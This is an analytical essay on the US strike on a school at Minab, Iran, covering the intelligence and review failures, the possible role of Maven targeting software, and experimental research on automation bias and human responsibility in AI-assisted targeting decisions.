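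Reported death tolls from the strike on the Iranian school differ. Iranian officials initially said that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. It summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September and based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined lists naming dozens of victims and quickly matched some of them to names and ages on body bags and caskets.

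The missiles were Tomahawks, which the US Navy fires from ships and submarines. Neither Iran nor Israel has any, and Israel denies any part in the strike. President Donald Trump nevertheless suggested in the first days that Iran itself had hit the school.

By 11 March the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on it told the *New York Times* that the DIA had referred the building to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as a military target. Officers at Central Command then created the target coordinates from the DIA's outdated data.

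Even insiders had trouble explaining why the building was on the list. One person told the *Post* that it was listed as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot nearby was also a target, but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A third said there was at first some confusion about why the building was on the list at all. These people were looking back at one strike after it had become a scandal, and a crew with a launch time to meet would have had much less chance of working out why the building was listed.

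### The checks that failed

In 2019 an analyst recorded changes to the site in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to two summaries of the Bloomberg investigation, one by Erfan and one by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The correction therefore existed for about seven years without reaching the people who chose targets.

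When DIA data are out of date, intelligence officers are expected to update them with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Central Command's officers must also check what other agencies send them. In March, investigators could not yet say why nobody had done this for the school. The DIA had historically given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, and a person familiar with the process told the *Post* that the volume of targets might have overwhelmed the analysts.

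Reviewers would normally recheck a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Former military leaders told Albergotti that if the reviewers noticed anything odd, they would send the target for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the current image might not have known that the wall and separate entrance were new.

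CNN reported in July, citing sources, that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence behind targets in Iran was years old and, as Common Dreams quotes the report, "needed to be re-vetted". Until then, it had looked as though busy staff had missed the problem. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources said that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they wanted to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

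As described, the warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. A commander who ignored them accepted an unknown risk of hitting the wrong target, which is different from knowingly approving an attack on children. But the commander could have ordered another look at the site without knowing about the school.

A civilian harm team might also have caught the error. According to Erfan's summary, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that removed about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's staff for reducing civilian harm, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A reviewer working only from the DIA entry might have missed the school too, but one whose job was to look for civilians would have had more reason to search for the building online.

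### Whether AI contributed

Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to common human error. Albergotti's sources agreed and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to help build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

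The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports that view. During the Kosovo war, American aircraft struck the embassy and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The targeting process failed in much the same way as it did at Minab, although this was long before anyone used Maven.

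According to the September reports, investigators found that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Erfan's article describes over-reliance on AI as one of several failures, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts, although its headline says that the Pentagon blamed AI. This finding and the March accounts can both be true. Even if Maven did not invent the target, it could have contributed to the error, because staff may have checked less carefully if they believed the software was checking for them.

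Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it gave Maven new functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that software could have done the check that some staff thought it was already doing, though it does not prove that Maven was defective, because companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause.

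If both Palantir and the investigators are right, staff relied on a safeguard that Palantir had never promised. Whoever trained the staff and wrote their procedures would be mainly responsible for that, though Palantir might share responsibility if it had let its customers believe that Maven could do more. The reports do not cover what Palantir told its customers.

It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this on 12 March. A former senior defence official told the *Post* that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the *Post* could not establish whether the school was one of them. Maven may have added the building to the list, raised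 its ranking, or only passed an existing entry to the next person more quickly.

Speed might have mattered even if the software made no mistake. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, but questions how much scrutiny was realistic at the pace Maven made possible. Commanders chose to use the time Maven saved to attack more targets rather than re-check old entries.

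### An unpublished investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a weapon hit and what damage it did. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon had not ordered this stage by early July. They called the delay unprecedented for such a notable strike.

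A US official gave Cohen another explanation, saying a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this investigation was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official said the delay since then came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and allowed only a handful of officers to see them, so other commanders still attacking Iran could not learn from them.

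About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in the summer. Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not released it and said the incident was still under investigation. Almost everything known about the internal failures therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to blame another agency. The military has not publicly named the officer who approved the target.

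### Who could have found the error

The agency responsible for the database entry was best placed to find the error early. It had years to compare the entry with satellite images, and a single correction would have reached everyone who used the database afterwards. The *Post*'s source thought either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for the entry. That uncertainty is troubling because each could have assumed the other was keeping the entry up to date.

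Central Command's reviewers had a later chance to check the building. They had less time but a stronger reason to look, because they knew it might soon be bombed. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. But legal advisers depended on the reviewers, and a lawyer who read only that the building was a naval facility had no obvious legal problem to raise.

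The senior commanders were probably the last people who could have prevented the strike. If CNN's sources are right, they had been warned that the intelligence was old and had the authority to wait. They could argue that delay would give Iran time to move its forces or strike first. That would be a serious argument for a mobile missile launcher, but it is weaker for a building on a known site, which would still be there after an analyst spent a few minutes checking a recent photograph. The commanders could have removed the fixed targets with the oldest intelligence from the first day's list and still attacked the rest.

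The launch crew had the least chance of finding the error. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they could see the school or knew about the warnings. They could have refused to fire, but they had no apparent reason to.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. As far as anyone has reported, humans made that decision at Minab. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Approval gives operators little control if they see only a label and have no time to question it. Branka Marijan makes a similar point in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Marijan warns that faster targeting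 can turn human judgement into a matter of procedure.

That description fits the legal advisers and the launch crew at Minab better than it fits the senior commanders. According to CNN, the commanders had a warning they could have acted on, but they put speed first.

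## How much a human check adds

Several people whose job was to check targets did not stop the strike on the school at Minab, and more checkers might not have either. An extra approver reduces error only if they can tell valid targets from invalid ones and they know or notice something that earlier approvers did not. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much difference this makes.

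Suppose a system sorts through 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are valid targets. It flags 90 of the valid ones and 45 of the others, so 67 per cent of its flags are right. A reviewer with independent information then examines every flag, and accepts 90 per cent of the valid ones and 20 per cent of the invalid ones. That leaves 81 valid and 9 invalid targets, so 90 per cent of the list is right. If a second reviewer, equally good and independent, must also approve each target, about 73 valid and 2 invalid targets remain, so 98 per cent of the list is right, but it leaves out 27 of the 100 valid targets.

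| Who must approve | Valid targets left | Invalid targets left | Share right | Valid targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (system's flags only) | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| One reviewer | 81 | 9 | 90% | 19 |
| Two independent reviewers | 73 | 2 | 98% | 27 |
| Three independent reviewers | 66 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% | 34 |
| Two reviewers, the second following the first | 81 | 9 | 90% | 19 |

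Each independent reviewer accepts 90 per cent of valid flags and 20 per cent of invalid ones, which multiplies the odds that an approved target is valid by 4.5. The first reviewer raises the odds from 2:1 to 9:1, and the second raises them to about 40:1, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The first reviewer removes 36 mistakes and loses 9 valid targets, while the third removes one or two mistakes and loses 7. A commander might accept that trade-off if the mistakes are family homes wrongly approved as targets, but perhaps not if the missed targets are missile launchers about to fire.

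If the system's list is worse, the same reviewer's final list is much less accurate. Suppose a commander lowers the system's threshold, so that it flags 95 valid targets and 190 others. One reviewer now leaves about 86 valid and 38 invalid targets, so only 69 per cent of the list is right, hardly better than the system's own flags before the change. A second independent reviewer is needed to get back to about 91 per cent. The reviewers may also be less accurate than before, because they have 285 flags to examine instead of 135.

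### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculation treats two reviewers as independent if, for any given target, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Putting them in separate offices does not guarantee independence.

The simplest way for a second reviewer to lose independence is to copy the first. A reviewer who always copies changes nothing, as the last row of the table shows. One who copies half the time and judges the rest properly leaves about 77 valid and 5 invalid targets, so 93 per cent of those left are valid.

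Careful reviewers can also make the same mistakes because they use the same evidence. Suppose that 5 of the 9 invalid targets got past the first reviewer because a database describes them wrongly. A second reviewer who works carefully from the same database will pass all 5, and probably one of the other 4. The final list is again about 93 per cent right, no more accurate than with the reviewer who copied half the time. Adding more reviewers who use the same database would not remove those 5 targets.

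Not everyone who signs off on an attack is a reviewer in this sense. A legal adviser who relies on the analysts' identification of a building, as at Minab, can catch errors of law but does not raise the odds that the identification is correct.

Having a colleague can also make people less careful. According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, people who share a task with co-workers tend to feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to them, and the same can happen with a machine. If two reviewers are each less careful because of the other, the second check may add less than the table suggests and could even make the first less effective.

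### The Responsibility Quantification model

Besides judging a check by its accuracy, one can ask how much of the final decision came from the person and how much from the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a formula for this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, using autonomous weapons as their main example.

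Their subject is causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that a person's own contribution explains. They measure it with entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. For a choice X, where p(x) is the probability of each possible action x, the entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If someone always does the same thing, the entropy is 0. If two actions are equally likely, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

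The formula for responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, such as engaging a target or leaving it alone. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The slash inside the brackets means "given", so the first term is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once all the machine's variables are known. Dividing it by the total uncertainty gives a number between 0, when the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1, when they provide no information about it.

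When a machine only labels objects and a person makes the choice, the formula simplifies to H(X/Y) ÷ H(X), where Y is the label and X is the person's choice. Suppose the machine labels 50 objects as targets and 50 as harmless. An operator who always follows the label has a responsibility of 0, because anyone who knows the label knows the decision. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) cite Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's example of an operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises a weapon to fire every time a light comes on, and who is therefore in the loop but contributes almost nothing.

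Now let the operator reverse 5 labels of each kind. He still engages 50 objects, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Given either label, he follows it with a probability of 0.9 and reverses it with a probability of 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

His responsibility is therefore about 47 per cent, although he changed only 10 per cent of the decisions. The figures differ because responsibility is calculated from entropy, which rises steeply when something predictable becomes slightly less predictable.

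The result also depends on which cases go into the calculation, so an army could truthfully publish two different figures for the same reviewer. The first reviewer in the earlier example rejected 45 of the 135 flagged candidates and never saw the 865 that the system left out. The reviewer's responsibility is about 28 per cent over all 1,000 candidates, but it rises to 100 per cent if an analyst counts only the flagged candidates and the flag is the only machine variable. Because all 135 were flagged, the flag cannot explain why some were approved and others rejected.

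The model includes only one person, but the same reasoning applies to a second reviewer if the first reviewer's decision is treated as already known. A second reviewer who judges independently then accounts for about 15 per cent of the uncertainty in the final list, while one who copies the first reviewer accounts for none.

### Applying it to a weapon

In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon detects and classifies objects and carries out the engagement, but a person can decide for or against engaging each object. Both the person and the machine work from imperfect evidence. Their "sensitivity" is their ability to tell targets from other objects, and it is 0 for someone who can only guess. The calculations use sensitivities from 0.6 (poor) to 3 (good) and assume that a fifth of the objects are targets.

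The operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent. When they are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 per cent, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change his mind.

Disagreement about which mistakes are worse can raise the operator's share of responsibility again. If the designers worried mainly about missing targets and the operator worries mainly about hitting civilians, he has good reason to overrule even a machine that is better than he is at telling the two apart. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference in priorities raised his share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

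The model gives the same result for a person in the loop and a person on the loop if both have the same information and make the same choices. But it does not account for time. If the operator hesitates, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in the loop.

The weapon example also assumes that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and observes something uncorrelated with what the machine measures. For example, the operator might look at an object that the machine tracks by its electromagnetic signature. The two reviewers had to be independent in the same way. A pilot who bombs through cloud has no independent observation, and an analyst who reads only the machine's summary may not have one either.

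### What people did and what they felt

Douer and Meyer tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it came from a group of mostly short ones, which were sound items, or mostly long ones, which were defects. A red or green square showed how a classification system had labeled the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defect.

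The first experiment had 60 students, half with an easy version of the task and half with a hard one. Each student did 100 rounds with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one, and the first 50 rounds with each were mainly practice. The second experiment gave another 30 students the hard version and two accurate systems. One system was set to give each kind of mistake the same weight as the students did. The other was set so strongly against missing defects that it also marked 65 per cent of sound items as defective.

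The table compares the responsibility of an ideally rational person, the responsibility calculated from the students' behaviour, and the students' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how responsible they felt.

| Students and system | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, less accurate system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, less accurate system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
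| Easy task, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation of 0.98 between the theoretical and measured averages makes the model look more precise than it was, because a correlation can be high even when people consistently do more than the theory recommends. According to the theory, students with the hard task and an accurate system should have contributed 12 per cent, but they contributed 46 per cent. They overestimated their own ability, and their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. The second experiment produced almost the same gap with different students.

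The students felt more responsible when their measured responsibility was higher, but their feelings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. An officer who has heard that a targeting system is excellent could similarly feel less responsible before using it. However, the students learned after every round whether they had been right, and their mistakes harmed nobody. An analyst who approves a target may wait months to find out, or never find out.

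### Judging somebody else's share

In a third experiment, another 60 students worked in pairs, with one doing the hard task while the other watched. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, found that students in both roles assessed responsibility in broadly similar ways. But those doing the task tended to blame bad results on the system, while the observers didn't take enough account of the system's abilities when they judged the person using it.

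The difference was much larger in a cheese factory. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alarm that alerts an operator when a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. The alarm is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Cleaning a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check the tank costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even an operator who suspects a false alarm does best on average by obeying it, so the operator's calculated responsibility is 0.

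The researchers then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the person who obeyed the alarm bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker assigned that person all or nearly all of it. There were only five respondents, and Douer and colleagues call their answers anecdotal.

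The managers had a point, though, because the calculation allowed only two choices, cleaning the tank or spending 15 minutes inspecting it. In the story, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The supervisor said that the operator could have called the shift manager back to ask, but the calculation left out that option. A targeting officer's calculated responsibility could be just as misleading if the calculation left out telephoning an analyst who knew the building.

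Other studies suggest that people look for a human to hold responsible, and that a person's place in the chain affects how responsible they feel. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person and an AI swapped roles in a story about hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause and more to blame than the AI when the two made equivalent contributions. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants who gave orders rated their responsibility for the outcome at 81 or 82 per cent on average, while intermediaries rated theirs at 56 per cent.

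### Random overrides and careless approval

An operator can raise the responsibility measure without improving the decisions. In the example of 100 labelled objects, suppose the machine labels 90 correctly and makes 5 errors of each kind. One operator knows the area and reverses exactly the 10 wrong labels, so all 100 decisions are right. A bored operator reverses 5 labels of each kind at random, which leaves 82 decisions right on average. A third operator has bad information and reverses 10 correct labels, which leaves 80 right. All three have a measured responsibility of 47 per cent.

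Douer and Meyer's theoretical figure partly avoids this problem because it assumes that the operator overrules the machine only for good reason. The measured figure can rise even when operators overrule the machine for no good reason, so an army that set a minimum level of measured responsibility as proof of human control could meet it by encouraging pointless rejections.

A low measured responsibility is not an excuse either. An officer might have an hour for each target, access to all the evidence and orders to examine it, yet approve every flag without reading it. The officer's measured responsibility would be 0, the same as for someone locked in a room with a light and a button, but most people would blame the officer far more. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* explains that causal contribution alone cannot settle such judgements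 because people may also consider someone's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error.

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. They worry mainly about operators who take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Comparing their theoretical and measured figures could also help to identify careless officers. If a rational reviewer with the same evidence would have contributed 28 per cent and the officer contributed nothing, the officer probably never made the check.

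The original measure averages over many decisions, so it cannot show what a person contributed to a single strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew.

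In one example, a warning system reports a threat. That report alone would put the chance of a threat at 72 per cent, while the operator's own observation alone would put it at 1 per cent. Taken together, they put it at 8 per cent. By this measure, the operator supplies 79 per cent of the information. Ignoring the warning is reasonable, even though the threat turns out to be real.

The reasonableness score depends on the values assigned to each outcome, and even on their scale. In the same example, obeying the warning scores almost 0, but dividing all the values by ten raises that to about 20 per cent, though nothing about the situation has changed. Before an inquiry could use the score, someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for a dead civilian or a missed missile launcher, and justify the scale.

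### The commander who set the threshold

The model also leaves out a commander who sets the machine's limits but takes no part in individual decisions. A fixed threshold has an entropy of 0, so the formula counts its effects as part of the machine's contribution. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold let 29 more invalid targets and four or five more valid ones past the first reviewer, even though the reviewer was exactly as careful as before.

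To find the commander's contribution, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened under the old threshold. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's model of responsibility, which Douer and Meyer summarise, uses this kind of comparison. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that person's choice. If the system flagged someone only because the commander had lowered the threshold, N is 0 and the commander's responsibility for the attack on that person is 1.

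Douer and Meyer think this model has limited value for designing systems, because it deals with a known set of actions and ignores probabilities. These limits matter less in an inquiry into a strike that has already happened. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) offers a way to include probabilities. The paper is about climate action, but its method represents decisions as a branching tree, and a commander's choice of threshold could be one of the early branches.

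Douer and Meyer's formula, if extended to the second reviewer who merely copied the first, gives a responsibility of 0, because copying added nothing to the first reviewer's decision. If an attack needs both approvals, Chockler and Halpern's model instead gives each reviewer 1, because either could have stopped the attack by refusing.

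## Experiments on operators and commanders

Calculations of this kind assume that reviewers look at the evidence and make up their own minds. Psychologists have tested whether people do so after seeing a machine's recommendation, mostly in experiments where one person decides without a superior. They have separately measured how people feel when they give, pass on or carry out an order to hurt someone, but those experiments included no adviser.

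### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants first learned to recognise each side's aircraft. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They randomised whether its advice was correct.

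Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. As their knowledge and experience of AI increased, their willingness to follow it first rose and then fell. The estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at its peak and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this evidence, giving officers a one-day introduction to AI might increase their trust in it without improving their judgement.

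But the adviser was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants did about as well as guessing in the practice rounds, getting just over half right, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants aged 25 or younger who had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for a cadet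 and 18 per cent for a civilian, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, and cared little whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

According to the study, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The figure is probably too high, because the study counts advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. The totals suggest that the 45 per cent includes rounds in which the participant agreed with the AI from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept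 the answer would count as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Military training may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice better, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and had scored 77 per cent during practice, compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used AI tools. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none was yet an officer.

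### A robot that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in two simulated drone campaigns. In each round, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their identification before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

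| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

The robot's appearance had little effect. In the first experiment, a life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, participants changed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box. When the robot happened to agree, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no information.

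Holbrook and colleagues call these changes of answer overtrust, since the robot had introduced itself as fallible and then disagreed half the time. But the participants did not know that its answers were random. They were unsure of their own memories, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable for them to change their answers. They were wrong about the robot but had little chance to find out, because they were never told after a round who had been right, much like an officer who never hears what a strike hit.

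The gap between these results and those from West Point is large, although the two are not directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. The most likely reason for the gap is that the cadets could check an aircraft against a guide, while the drone players had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen briefly. An analyst with the imagery open on a screen is in a position more like the cadets', while a pilot with a set of coordinates is more like the drone players.

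The drone players were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests they took the task seriously. But Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures and that other researchers should repeat it with soldiers.

### Cadets as drone operators

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have run several experiments on cadets and, more recently, serving officers. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes the original task, which was given to 31 cadets. Each cadet saw a simulated radar display showing 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but an attack could kill any allies nearby. The cadets decided whether to attack without help, with processed information about the enemy and the risk to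 allies, or with a recommendation.

For *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same group gave cadets an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult rounds. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. The result for the conservative AI suggests that people can feel less responsible even when a machine gives them no excuse to attack.

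In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, who had 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and others clearly ruled it out. In the morally difficult ones, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 60 per cent of these cases.

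After each decision, participants rated their responsibility from −100, not at all responsible, to 100, fully responsible. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4. The differences are statistically significant, but the AI's effect was 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The researchers report no effect of AI or time pressure on how often participants attacked.

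In a related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again played drone operators, this time with an AI that was sometimes obviously wrong. They were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. Having less time to decide did not strengthen this effect. They felt less responsible when using the AI, especially when rushed, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong.

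That finding on time pressure conflicts with some earlier work. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the software's mistakes when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The tasks differ. A grossly wrong recommendation to bomb someone may be easy to spot even in a hurry, but a wrong vehicle assignment, or a plausible but outdated label on a building, takes longer to find. The Belgian result is therefore weak support for approving targets in seconds.

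### Three months with the same adviser

Most of these participants had only just met their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had already worked with an assistant during three months of command-and-control exercises. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats.

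Each cadet then faced a hypothetical war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, which caused the fewest deaths in total. The cadets chose once alone, once after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and once after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

The first recommendation changed the choices of 49 per cent of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48 per cent of those with a human adviser, although some cadets said they distrusted the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first recommendation, 28 changed again after the second, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original choice.

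The dilemma had no correct answer, so this does not show that the cadets became less accurate. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order. The second was closer to what most of them had originally thought, so they may have been returning to their own view as much as obeying the assistant. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the effects of robot and human advice.

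The result still matters to commanders because an adviser can change an officer's decision by emphasising one consideration over another. The adviser need not give any false information, so anyone checking the facts afterwards would find no error.

### How researchers measure agency

The experiments on orders use two measures that are easy to confuse. Felt responsibility is what people report when a researcher asks how responsible they were. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. People may give flattering answers about themselves, so researchers often measure agency indirectly, through a distortion in how people perceive time.

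When a tone follows a key press by half a second, people judge the interval to be shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily than if something else caused the movement, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls it. Psychologists call this shortening intentional binding and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

The two measures can change in different directions. In the experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs, the indirect measure showed more agency in morally difficult rounds, while the cadets reported less responsibility with either AI. Neither measure shows who was legally or morally responsible, or whether the decision was good.

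### Giving the order and pressing the key

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) examined whether responsibility passes from the person who obeys to the person who commands, or disappears. In the first experiment, 36 women took part in groups of three, taking turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent sat opposite the victim and pressed one of two keys. Both keys sounded a tone, but one also delivered a painful electric shock, at a strength adjusted for each person, and earned the agent five cents. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander chose and gave the order, and both commander and agent earned money for each shock.

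When agents chose freely, they estimated the interval before the tone at 437 milliseconds on average. Under orders, their average estimate rose to 487 milliseconds, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Commanders estimated 475 milliseconds when they only watched and 477 when they gave the orders, so by this measure, giving orders did not strengthen their sense of agency.

The women rated their responsibility at 89 per cent as free agents and 41 per cent as agents under orders. As commanders giving orders, they rated it at 81.5 per cent, not significantly lower than as free agents. So the commanders said they were responsible, even though they did not perceive the time interval as people do when they cause something themselves.

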